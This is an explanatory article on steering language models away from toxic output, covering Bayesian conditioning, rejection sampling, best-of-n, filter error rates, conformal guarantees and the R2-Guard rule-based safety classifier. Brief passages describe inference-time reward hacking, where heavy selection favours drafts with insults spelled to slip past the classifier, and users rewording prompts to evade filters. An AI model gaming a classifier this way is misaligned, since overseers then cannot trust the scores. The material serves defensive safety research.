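# Steering language models away from toxic text with probabilistic inference

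## What does it mean to steer text by probabilistic inference?

Steering by probabilistic inference controls what a language model writes without retraining it. A second procedure estimates how likely the model's text is to be toxic, and uses the estimate to reject, reweight or redirect that text. The methods differ a lot in how much compute and access to the model they need, but nearly all of them approximate the model's own distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being non-toxic.

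A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prefix (the prompt plus whatever it has generated so far) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler draws one token from these probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

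$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The base model is the unmodified model that supplies $p$ and whose output someone wants to steer. It may or may not have had chat training.

Steering also requires a toxicity classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Most of the research relies on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and old results will then be hard to reproduce. Perspective's developers calibrated its scores against human labels, so *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats a score as a probability. About 70% of all texts that score 0.7 should be toxic. Steering depends on this interpretation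 because it multiplies the classifier's output by the language model's probabilities, treating both as probabilities.

### The target distribution

Write $s(x)$ for the non-toxic score of a finished text, that is, one minus its toxicity score, read as $p(\text{non-toxic} \mid x)$. Bayes' rule then gives the target distribution:

$$p(x \mid \text{non-toxic}) = \frac{p(x)\, s(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p(x')\, s(x')$$

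*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the standard Bayesian names for these parts. The base model is the prior, the classifier is the likelihood, and the target is the posterior. $Z$, the evidence, is the probability that a text drawn from the base model has the desired property.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that after "The referee was" a base model can write only three things.

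| Continuation | Base probability | Non-toxic score | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair today | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.490 | 0.705 |
| a pro | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.273 |
| a [insult] | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

The products sum to $Z = 0.695$, and dividing each by 0.695 gives the last column. The insult falls from 30% of outputs to about 2%. The ratio between the two harmless continuations is now 2.6 to 1, close to the original 2.5 to 1. Keeping that ratio is the reason to condition the model, since a program that always printed the same polite sentence would be even less toxic. In *FUDGE*, a paper on steering with a small second model, Yang and Klein (2021) make the same point about translation, that formal English is no use if it has lost the meaning of the Spanish.

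The insult keeps some probability because the classifier gave a 5% chance that readers would find it acceptable. A stricter target replaces the classifier's score with a yes-or-no verdict, for example with a cutoff of 0.5. The insult's probability then drops to zero, and the other two rise to 0.714 and 0.286, a ratio of exactly 2.5 to 1. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) start from the strict target in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, then relax it because real classifiers are uncertain. When comparing results, it matters which target a method uses, because the soft target allows some toxic text by design.

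### The next-token rule

The formula above applies to finished texts, while a language model has to pick a token now. What it needs at that moment is the lookahead probability: the chance that a prefix will end as a non-toxic text, averaged over all continuations. For a prefix $x_{\le t}$,

$$a(x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\; s(x_{\le t}, x_{>t})$$

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, call this quantity the expected attribute probability. Bayes' rule for a single token now reads

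$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{non-toxic}) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{a(x_{\le t})}{a(x_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so in practice one multiplies each candidate's base probability by its lookahead probability and rescales the products to sum to one.

Applying the rule at every step samples exactly from the target distribution. In the product over all tokens, each denominator cancels the numerator of the step before, leaving $s(x)$, the lookahead value of the finished text, divided by $Z$, the lookahead value of the prompt.

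In the referee example, the model first chooses between "fair" and "a", each with base probability 0.5. "Fair" leads only to "fair today", so its lookahead probability is 0.98. After "a", the model writes "pro" with probability 0.4 and the insult with probability 0.6.

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

The products are 0.490 and 0.205. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "fair" a probability of 0.705 and lowers that of "a" from 0.5 to 0.295. If the sampler draws "a", it applies the rule again, which gives "pro" a probability of 0.38/0.41, or 0.927, and the insult 0.073. Multiplying these two probabilities by 0.295 gives 0.273 and 0.022, as in the table.

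The word "a" is harmless in itself, but it loses probability because of what this model tends to write next. A classifier that judged only the words so far would have had no basis for lowering it. Yang and Klein name this as the main difference between their method and earlier reweighting schemes, which scored only the existing text. Sometimes the correction changes which word is most likely. In lecture slides titled *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs* (2026), Van den Broeck uses the prefix "It's a pain", after which the base model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. Multiplying these by lookahead probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 gives 0.03 and 0.08, which makes "to" the more likely word.

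### Why the lookahead sum is out of reach

The base model computes the first factor of the rule in one pass. The second factor takes much more computation because it is a sum over all possible continuations. In the toy example, the sum after "a" had two terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens, roughly $10^{94}$, and each would need its own probability and classifier score.

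Some sums with a huge number of terms can be computed by a shortcut. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that we should not expect a general shortcut here, even for a property far simpler than toxicity, that the text ends at a given position. Their proof builds an artificial language model that writes $m$ random bits and treats them as true-or-false settings for the variables of a logical formula. If the settings make the formula true, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one more token before ending. The probability that the text ends straight after the bits is therefore the number of settings that satisfy the formula, divided by $2^m$. A fast way to compute that probability would also be a fast way to count a formula's solutions, which is a standard hard problem (#P-hard) with no known fast algorithm.

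This is a worst-case result about a contrived model. It leaves open how well one can estimate the sum for ordinary English, and practical steering relies on such estimates. The result also shows that the difficulty lies in conditioning on the future when the next token may depend on everything before it. Conditioning on the past takes no extra computation, because a user just supplies the prefix. In a simple Markov model, a fixed number of states summarises the past. Histories that end in the same state have the same probabilities for what comes next, so a program can compute each state's sum once and reuse it. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, has no such summary of the past.

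The classifier is also an obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues give the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky although no single word in it is. A neural classifier reads the text as a whole, and no one knows an efficient way to update its score for a prefix by processing only the newest token. So even a base model simple enough to sum over would not be enough if the classifier were an arbitrary neural network. Practical methods sample some possible continuations, train another model to estimate the sum, or substitute simpler models for which the sum can be computed exactly. All of these methods only approximate the target. Pachet and Roy call the resulting distortion a hidden bias. In general, nobody knows which valid texts the procedure has made too rare or eliminated.

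### What the user can see of the model

How much of this a user can do depends on their access to the base model. With *text-only access*, the user can send prompts, read replies, and score and discard finished texts. They can't see token probabilities, so they can't apply the next-token rule directly. With *probability access*, the user can also read and alter the next-token probabilities, but not the weights, the learned numbers inside the model. The term "black box" covers both. A user with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would change its output. PPLM, an early steering method, uses gradients from a classifier to push the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. It is slow, taking 14 seconds per continuation in Gehman and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

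Access to a model's probabilities is enough to apply the next-token rule, provided the lookahead estimate comes from another source. Models output logits, which are unnormalised log-probabilities, so multiplying a token's probability by a factor means adding the factor's logarithm to the token's logit. In the referee example, adding $\ln 0.41 = -0.89$ to the logit of "a" and $\ln 0.98 = -0.02$ to that of "fair" applies the rule exactly.

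Commercial services offer a narrow version of this. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* interface describes one setting that returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and another that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. The user sets the biases once per request, but the rule requires new ones after every token, so following it would take a separate request per token. The page also warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before answering. In 2025 Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its own cloud listed both settings as unsupported for reasoning models, and a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. Customers of many commercial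 models therefore get only text. Getting the full probabilities mostly requires running a model with downloadable weights, which also makes it possible to use gradients.

### How researchers measure toxicity and fluency

The standard test is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have held few toxic ones. They used the first half of each sentence as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not.

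A model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Two numbers summarise the outcome:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the worst toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 tries, so they look very different from everyday error rates. The unsteered referee model writes its insult 30% of the time, so 25 draws are almost certain to include one. Exact steering cuts the rate fourteenfold, to 2.2%, but the chance of at least one insult in 25 draws is still $1 - 0.978^{25}$, or about 42%.

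A steering method can also do well on toxicity by producing bland or broken text, so papers report perplexity alongside. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model $r$. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ln r(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is only a rough proxy for fluency. For example, Shakespeare's couplets averaged 334 when Yang and Klein scored them with GPT-1, compared with 44 for GPT-2's.

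Much of the work on detoxification followed from the finding that language models often produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. Gehman and colleagues tested five models of the time, including GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 and expected maximum toxicity from 0.49 to 0.58. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability ranged from 0.82 to 0.90. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better on non-toxic prompts than the far smaller GPT-2 (toxicity probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, respectively), and the lowest figure, 0.44, came from a model set to write like Wikipedia. Some of the non-toxic prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an open quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", where an insult is one likely continuation.

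*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 outputs scored above 0.5, so these numbers do not mean that half of GPT-2's sentences were toxic. The risk also varies widely between prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes running 1,000 of the prompts 100 times each through Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, two newer models without chat training, and scoring the results with a different classifier. Most prompts never produced toxic text in either model, but one, about a "band of merry Trump-", did so in 27 of 100 runs of Llama.

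The 2020 results are also dated because those models simply continued text. Developers now train most models the public uses to follow instructions and decline abusive requests. *TriEval* (2026) reports that four chat-trained models from four companies refused every explicit request for a hurtful message. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-trained version. Toxicity fell from 20.3% to 2.6% on harmless prompts and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. The paper defines these percentages loosely, so they are more useful for comparing the two versions than for comparison with the 2020 results.

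This training changes $p$ and raises $Z$, so steering has less toxic text to remove, especially on harmless prompts. Further training can reverse some of this gain. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured an expected toxicity of 17.7% for instruction-trained models on 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection. The figure was 41.9% for versions that developers had further trained on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and still 40.9% when those versions were told to avoid toxic language.

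## What can be done when only finished text is visible?

A user who sees only finished replies can still sample exactly from the target distribution by scoring drafts and rejecting some of them. The number of extra drafts needed depends mostly on how often the base model writes something acceptable.

Newer commercial models have put more customers in this position. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has restricted token probabilities for reasoning models since the release of o1-preview. However, according to the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models return them when reasoning is switched off, unless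 the user also asks for output in a fixed data format. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* also got them from GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model. These are users' accounts, and none covers anything newer than the GPT-5 series.

### Rejection sampling

The exact method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951:

1. Draw a complete reply $x$ from the base model.
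2. Compute its non-toxic score $s(x)$.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below $s(x)$, keep the reply. Otherwise discard the reply and go back to step 1.

The probability that one round produces a particular text $x$ and keeps it is $p(x)\,s(x)$. Summing this over all texts gives $Z$, the probability that a round keeps any text. Among the kept texts, $x$ therefore has probability $p(x)\,s(x)/Z$, which is the target distribution. The user doesn't need to know $p(x)$, because the model already produces each text with that probability.

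In the referee example, 1,000 drafts would contain about 500 of "fair today", 200 of "a pro" and 300 insults. The procedure keeps 490, 190 and 15 of these, respectively. Insults make up 2.2% of the 695 drafts kept, the same share as in the target. For the strict target, the user keeps every reply that passes the cutoff and discards the rest.

Each round succeeds with probability $Z$, so a reply takes $1/Z$ drafts on average, or 1.44 in the referee example. That average is low, but as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, nothing limits how many drafts a user may have to reject before one passes. A real system needs a cap on drafts and a fallback for when it reaches the cap, such as declining to answer. With a cap of five drafts, the referee model would fail to produce a passing draft about 0.3% of the time.

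The number of drafts needed rises sharply when acceptable text is rare. If $Z$ is 0.01, getting an acceptable reply takes 100 drafts on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all fail. Getting at least one acceptable reply with 99% certainty takes 459 drafts. A few such prompts can account for most of the drafts generated. Suppose that 99 prompts out of 100 have $Z = 0.99$ and one has $Z = 0.001$. The average is then 11 drafts per prompt, nearly all of it due to the one prompt with the low $Z$.

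Remembering rejected drafts can do little to prevent further rejections. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports tests on fuzzing, the generation of odd inputs to find software bugs, where a sampler that learned from its rejections still rejected over 99% of its drafts after 1,000 samples. An improved version that also ruled out other dead-end prefixes lowered the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples. This improvement relies on formal rules under which some prefixes can never lead to a valid output, and a toxicity classifier can rarely rule out an unfinished sentence with the same certainty.

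Another way to avoid drawing many full drafts is to replace only the bad part of a reply. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the reply each time the model finishes a claim, roughly a sentence, and redraws only that claim if a safety classifier flags it. On prompts designed to break a model's safety training, this took about 7 seconds per reply, compared with more than 40 for drawing ten full replies and keeping the safest, and the average risk was also lower. However, the method needs more than text-only access, because the program has to resume a reply from the middle and read the probabilities of full stops and line breaks to find where claims end.

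The paper also states a theorem that claim-by-claim redrawing samples the strict target exactly if one bad claim always makes the whole reply bad. This can't be right in general. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with harmless sentence A or B, and the next sentence is acceptable 90% of the time after A but 10% after B. Conditioning on an acceptable reply makes A nine times as likely as B. Redrawing only the second sentence leaves them equally likely, because the program never redraws the opening. This is the same lookahead problem that occurs with tokens.

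### Importance resampling and best-of-n

Rejection sampling has an unpredictable running time. Two related methods fix the number of drafts, $n$, in advance and give up exactness.

Importance resampling draws $n$ replies, scores them all, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its score:

$$\Pr(\text{pick } x_i) = \frac{s(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(x_j)}$$

With one draft, this method is the same as the base model, and it approaches the target as the number of drafts $n$ grows. Its weakness is that it must return something even if every draft is bad. In the referee example, it returns the insult 11% of the time with two drafts, 3.8% with four and 2.5% with ten, compared with 2.2% in the target.

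Best-of-n also draws $n$ replies but always keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out what this does to the distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a random draft scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-n returns $x$ with probability

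$$F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

The insult comes out only if all the drafts are insults, which has probability $0.3^n$.

| Method | fair today | a pro | a [insult] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Target distribution | 0.705 | 0.273 | 0.022 |
| Importance resampling, 4 drafts | 0.691 | 0.271 | 0.038 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.938 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

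Best-of-n removes the insult faster than conditioning does, and it nearly removes "a pro" as well. The classifier gave "a pro" a high score of 0.95, but it gave "fair today" 0.98, so best-of-n picks "fair today" whenever it is among the samples.

The usual measure of this kind of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over texts drawn from the steered distribution $q$. It is zero if steering changes nothing. Many papers had stated that for best-of-n it equals

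$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which uses natural logarithms, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 = 0.69$, however many drafts are taken, while the formula grows without limit. In the referee example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.49 and the bound is 0.64. The formula is close to exact when the drafts are unlikely to include the same reply twice, which is normal for all but very short text.

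The strict target diverges from the base model by $-\log Z$, which is 0.05 for a prompt that gets an acceptable reply 95% of the time. Best-of-10 diverges by up to 1.40, so on easy prompts best-of-n can change the output far more than removing toxic text requires. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the other direction by $n - 1 - \log n$, or 6.7 for ten drafts. This divergence is more sensitive to texts that the base model writes often and best-of-n almost never returns.

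This drift matters more because the classifier is sometimes wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the resulting failure, in which, past some point, more selection keeps raising the classifier's score while true quality falls. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an insult in a spelling that the classifier misses, and that these drafts happen to score higher than everything else. Best-of-10 returns one of them 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. Rejection sampling can't raise their share above $1/Z$ times the original 1%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n has this problem when $n$ is large and the scorer is imperfect, and proposes a method based on rejection sampling whose quality does not degrade as $n$ grows.

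Best-of-n is still popular because it is simple and works well by the usual measures. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it got more reward than reinforcement learning for a given amount of drift. But when the aim is to avoid toxic text rather than find the best text, there seems to be little reason to choose it over rejection sampling unless the amount of computation must be fixed.

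### What a filter lets through

The most basic use of a classifier is a filter that blocks any draft above a cutoff. How well it works depends on how common toxic drafts are as well as on the classifier. Suppose 5% of drafts are toxic, close to GPT-2's 4.2%, and the classifier flags 90% of toxic drafts and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 drafts:

| | Toxic | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 450 | 475 | 925 |
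| Passed | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed text is toxic is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.95} = 0.0055$$

The filter cuts the toxic share of output from 5% to 0.55%, but 475 of the 925 texts it blocks (51%) are clean. Drawing a new reply after each block takes only 10% more drafts, but the toxic share stays at 0.55% because every replacement goes through the same filter. Over 25 passed replies, the number that RealToxicityPrompts uses, the chance of at least one toxic text is still about 13%.

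The less often a model produces toxic text, the larger the share of blocked texts that are clean. If only 1% of drafts are toxic, 85% of blocked texts are clean. Most prompts in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* never led to toxic output, so any block on those prompts would have been a false alarm. A developer can reduce false alarms by loosening the cutoff, which lets more toxic text through, or by adding rules about context. False alarms may also be more common in some groups' language than in others'.

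Kang and colleagues list Perspective, Microsoft's Azure service, OpenAI's moderation tools and downloadable classifiers such as Llama Guard among the industry's standard filters. They warn that filters with a fixed threshold may discard harmless replies. The calculation above requires a filter's cutoff and error rates, but a customer can't learn these from a list of products, or find out which filter a given chatbot runs on its output.

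### Statistical guarantees

A classifier's score has no natural cutoff. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a sentence scored 0.85 for toxicity that could be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study. A family of methods called conformal risk control lets a developer use human ratings to choose a cutoff with a guarantee, and these methods need only text.

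*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a simple recipe, which applies to any measure of harm between 0 and 1. For toxicity it would go like this:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will face, generate a reply to each, and have people rate the replies.
2. For a given cutoff, average the human ratings of the $m$ replies that pass.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.
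4. Start with the strictest cutoff and loosen it step by step. Stop as soon as the average plus the margin exceeds the target $\alpha$, and use the last cutoff that met it.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration prompts, the true average harm of passed replies is then at most $\alpha$. The margin is large for small samples. With 1,000 passing replies and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043, so certifying a toxicity rate of at most 5% requires an observed rate below 0.7%. With 10,000 replies, the margin falls to 0.014, and an observed rate of 3.6% is enough.

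The guarantee doesn't depend on how the language model or the classifier works. It holds even with a poor classifier, though the cutoff is then stricter and there are more redraws or refusals.

An average can hide rare but severe failures, so Chen and colleagues control harm in the worst cases instead. Their main measure, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is the average harm among the worst prompts, such as the worst 10%. For each calibration prompt, they generate several replies and record the worst human rating among those that pass the cutoff. The guarantee therefore covers whichever passing reply the system shows.

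The experiments used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 replies per prompt from Llama 2 7B. The cutoff was set on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%, aiming for 95% confidence and tail averages between 0.15 and 0.35. All three versions of the method met their targets. One came closest to the targets and so needed the fewest redraws, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows very large. The other two are valid for finite samples but stricter than necessary. The method also needed fewer redraws when the classifier agreed more closely with the "human" ratings.

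The ratings for these replies came from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The classifier under test was a copy of Detoxify that the researchers had deliberately retrained on skewed data. This is a fair test of the statistics, but it provides little evidence about whether readers would find the surviving text acceptable. Other experiments of this kind have the same gap.

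The guarantee also requires the calibration prompts and future prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no statistical pattern would distinguish them. Most of these papers make the slightly stronger assumption that all prompts are drawn independently from one population. Users who change their prompts to get around a filter violate both assumptions.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, show the guarantee failing in this way. They use similar statistics to choose among system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. In their main experiment, 3,500 user queries were enough to find a system prompt that kept at least 92.5% of replies below a toxicity score of 0.05, with 95% confidence. They then computed an upper bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries and applied it to queries that people had written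 to provoke harmful answers. The bound was 0.00078 and the actual median was 0.00083, so the guarantee failed, though by a tiny amount. A version of the bound that corrects for the change in queries was 0.01541, which is valid but about 19 times the actual median. The correction also requires a sample of the new queries, which a developer won't have for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption. Their system adjusts the cutoff after every prompt, tightening it when recent harm is above the target and loosening it when harm is below. Over a long enough run, this keeps tail harm at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the prompts. In tests with Llama 3.2 3B and a target of 0.1, tail harm stayed close to the target while the researchers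 made the replies steadily more toxic. A fixed cutoff, set on the first 1,000 samples, was so strict that harm stayed far below the target. But the system needs a trustworthy harm rating after every round, and the tests again used Detoxify for this. The guarantee also covers only the run as a whole, so harm can exceed the target for parts of it.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict risk before the model answers. For each prompt, they give a lower bound on how many replies one could draw before the first toxic one, and the bounds should hold for 90% of prompts. If draws are independent and each is toxic with probability $q$, it takes $1/q$ draws on average to get a toxic one. Prompts with low bounds need stricter checks. In an experiment on RealToxicityPrompts with Llama 3.2 1B, which used about 30 million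 replies, the bounds held at close to the intended rate. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a developer can't assume it applies to just the prompts that look safest, or just those that mention a particular group.

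## Can logical rules improve a toxicity filter?

All the methods in the previous section depend on a classifier's score. Many moderation classifiers return a separate score for each type of harm, such as violence, self-harm or sexual content. The simplest way to combine these scores is to take the highest. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) instead uses logical rules, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", to estimate whether a text is unsafe. This is a broader category than toxic, and also covers subjects such as planning a crime. R2-Guard scores finished prompts or replies, so it needs text-only access to the language model.

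### How a rule changes the score

R²-Guard first uses existing classifiers to estimate the probability $p_i$ that a text $x$ belongs to each harm category $i$, and to directly estimate the probability $p_n$ that it is unsafe. It then revises $p_n$ using a Markov logic network, a probability model built from weighted logical rules.

The network considers every possible world, meaning every way of setting the $n$ variables (the categories and "unsafe") to true or false. Each world $\mu$ gets a value from the factor function:

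$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i} \;\times\; \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies rule } j]\Big)$$

The first part multiplies the classifiers' probabilities as if they were independent. The second part multiplies the result by $e^{w_j}$ for every rule the world satisfies, where $w_j$ is the rule's weight. The probability of "unsafe" is the total value of the worlds where it is true, divided by the total value of all worlds.

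Suppose a self-harm classifier gives a text a probability of 0.8, the direct estimate that the text is unsafe is 0.3, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 3. The only combination of labels that breaks the rule is one where the text contains self-harm but is not unsafe.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Value from scores | Rule factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.14 | 20.09 | 2.81 |
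| No | Yes | 0.06 | 20.09 | 1.21 |
| Yes | No | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 20.09 | 4.82 |

The two unsafe worlds make up 6.03 of the total of 9.40, so the unsafe probability rises from 0.3 to 0.64. Even an infinite weight would raise it only to 0.68. The rule also lowers the self-harm probability from 0.8 to 0.57, because a low unsafe estimate is evidence that the self-harm classifier is wrong.

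Kang and Li give the example of a text about a woman who wants to hurt herself after a drunken sexual encounter. Its category scores range from 0.32 to 0.45 and the direct estimate is 0.48, so a cutoff of 0.5 would let it through. The network raises the estimate to 0.63.

The full system has 52 rules. Direct rules, of which there are 35, each link one category to "unsafe". The other 17 are indirect rules that link categories to each other, such as "threatening hate implies hate". The categories come from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Perspective and Aegis, a family of guard models.

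### How a circuit shortens the sum

With 35 categories plus "unsafe", there are $2^{36}$ possible worlds, or about 69 billion. Kang and Li avoid summing over all of them by using a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products for computing probabilities. (Circuits can also encode word bans.) The procedure is:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each category and an edge for each implication between categories.
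2. Split it into clusters that have few edges between them.
3. For the first cluster, sum over worlds that contain only its categories and "unsafe".
4. Pass the resulting unsafe probability to the next cluster as its direct estimate, and repeat until the last cluster.

The amount of computation falls from the order of $2^n$ to the order of $\sum_k 2^{|C_k|}$, where $|C_k|$ is the number of categories in cluster $k$. If no rule connects two clusters, the result exactly equals the full sum, because each cluster multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by its own factor. In the published rule list, the indirect rules never link more than four categories. Grouping the categories by those links would give the exact answer with 168 small worlds in total.

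In Kang and Li's tests, the circuit took 0.006 seconds per text and the full network took 0.112 seconds, with equal accuracy. But the preprint of *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), which used fewer classifiers, had already reported the same timings, so they are weak evidence of how long a full sum over 36 variables takes.

### How the weights are learned

If labelled texts are available, R²-Guard can learn its rule weights from them, which Kang and Li call "real learning". It runs its classifiers on the texts and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between its predictions and the labels, a measure that penalises confident mistakes most.

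They also propose pseudo-learning, which needs no texts. It draws random category scores between 0 and 1 and discards any draw that breaks an implication, such as one with threatening hate above 0.5 but hate below 0.5. It labels a draw unsafe if any category exceeds 0.5, then fits the weights to these labels. Taken literally, this method would label almost all the training data unsafe. With 35 categories, fewer than one draw in a million would have every score below 0.5.

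On two datasets with training data, real learning did best, followed by pseudo-learning and then a fixed weight of 1 for every rule. But larger fixed weights work about as well as learned ones. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, a fixed weight of 10 scored 0.931 and pseudo-learning scored 0.927. The weights from pseudo-learning averaged 5.57.

### What the experiments found

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eleven other guards on six datasets, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect guard scores 1.

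| Dataset | Perspective | Llama Guard | Aegis (permissive) | Highest score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.928 |
| ToxicChat | 0.499 | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| XSTest | 0.671 | 0.765 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Overkill | 0.543 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.761 | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.583 | 0.737 | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.781 |
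| Average | 0.641 | 0.772 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.882 |

The "highest score" column is the fairest comparison because it uses R²-Guard's classifiers without the rules. The rules add about 0.03 on the five existing datasets and 0.14 on TwinSafety, a set of near-identical safe and unsafe sentences that Kang and Li wrote themselves. But taking the highest score works badly on TwinSafety, where Aegis alone nearly matches R²-Guard. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, averaged 0.745 across the six datasets.

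It is less clear how much of the gain comes from logic. Direct rules alone averaged 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised this to 0.882, which suggests that the links between categories matter most. But another part of the same test is hard to explain. According to the factor function, removing all direct rules and setting every weight to zero should both leave the direct unsafe estimate unchanged. On OpenAI's dataset, removing the rules gave 0.275 and setting the weights to zero gave 0.854, so the two experiments can't have used the same direct estimate. The baselines also don't include a simple trained formula for combining the scores, such as logistic regression, which might capture much of the gain without any rules.

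Rejection sampling from the soft target requires the guard's outputs to be calibrated. For example, 64% of texts with an output of 0.64 should be unsafe. A high AUPRC doesn't show that the outputs are calibrated, because AUPRC depends only on how the guard ranks texts.

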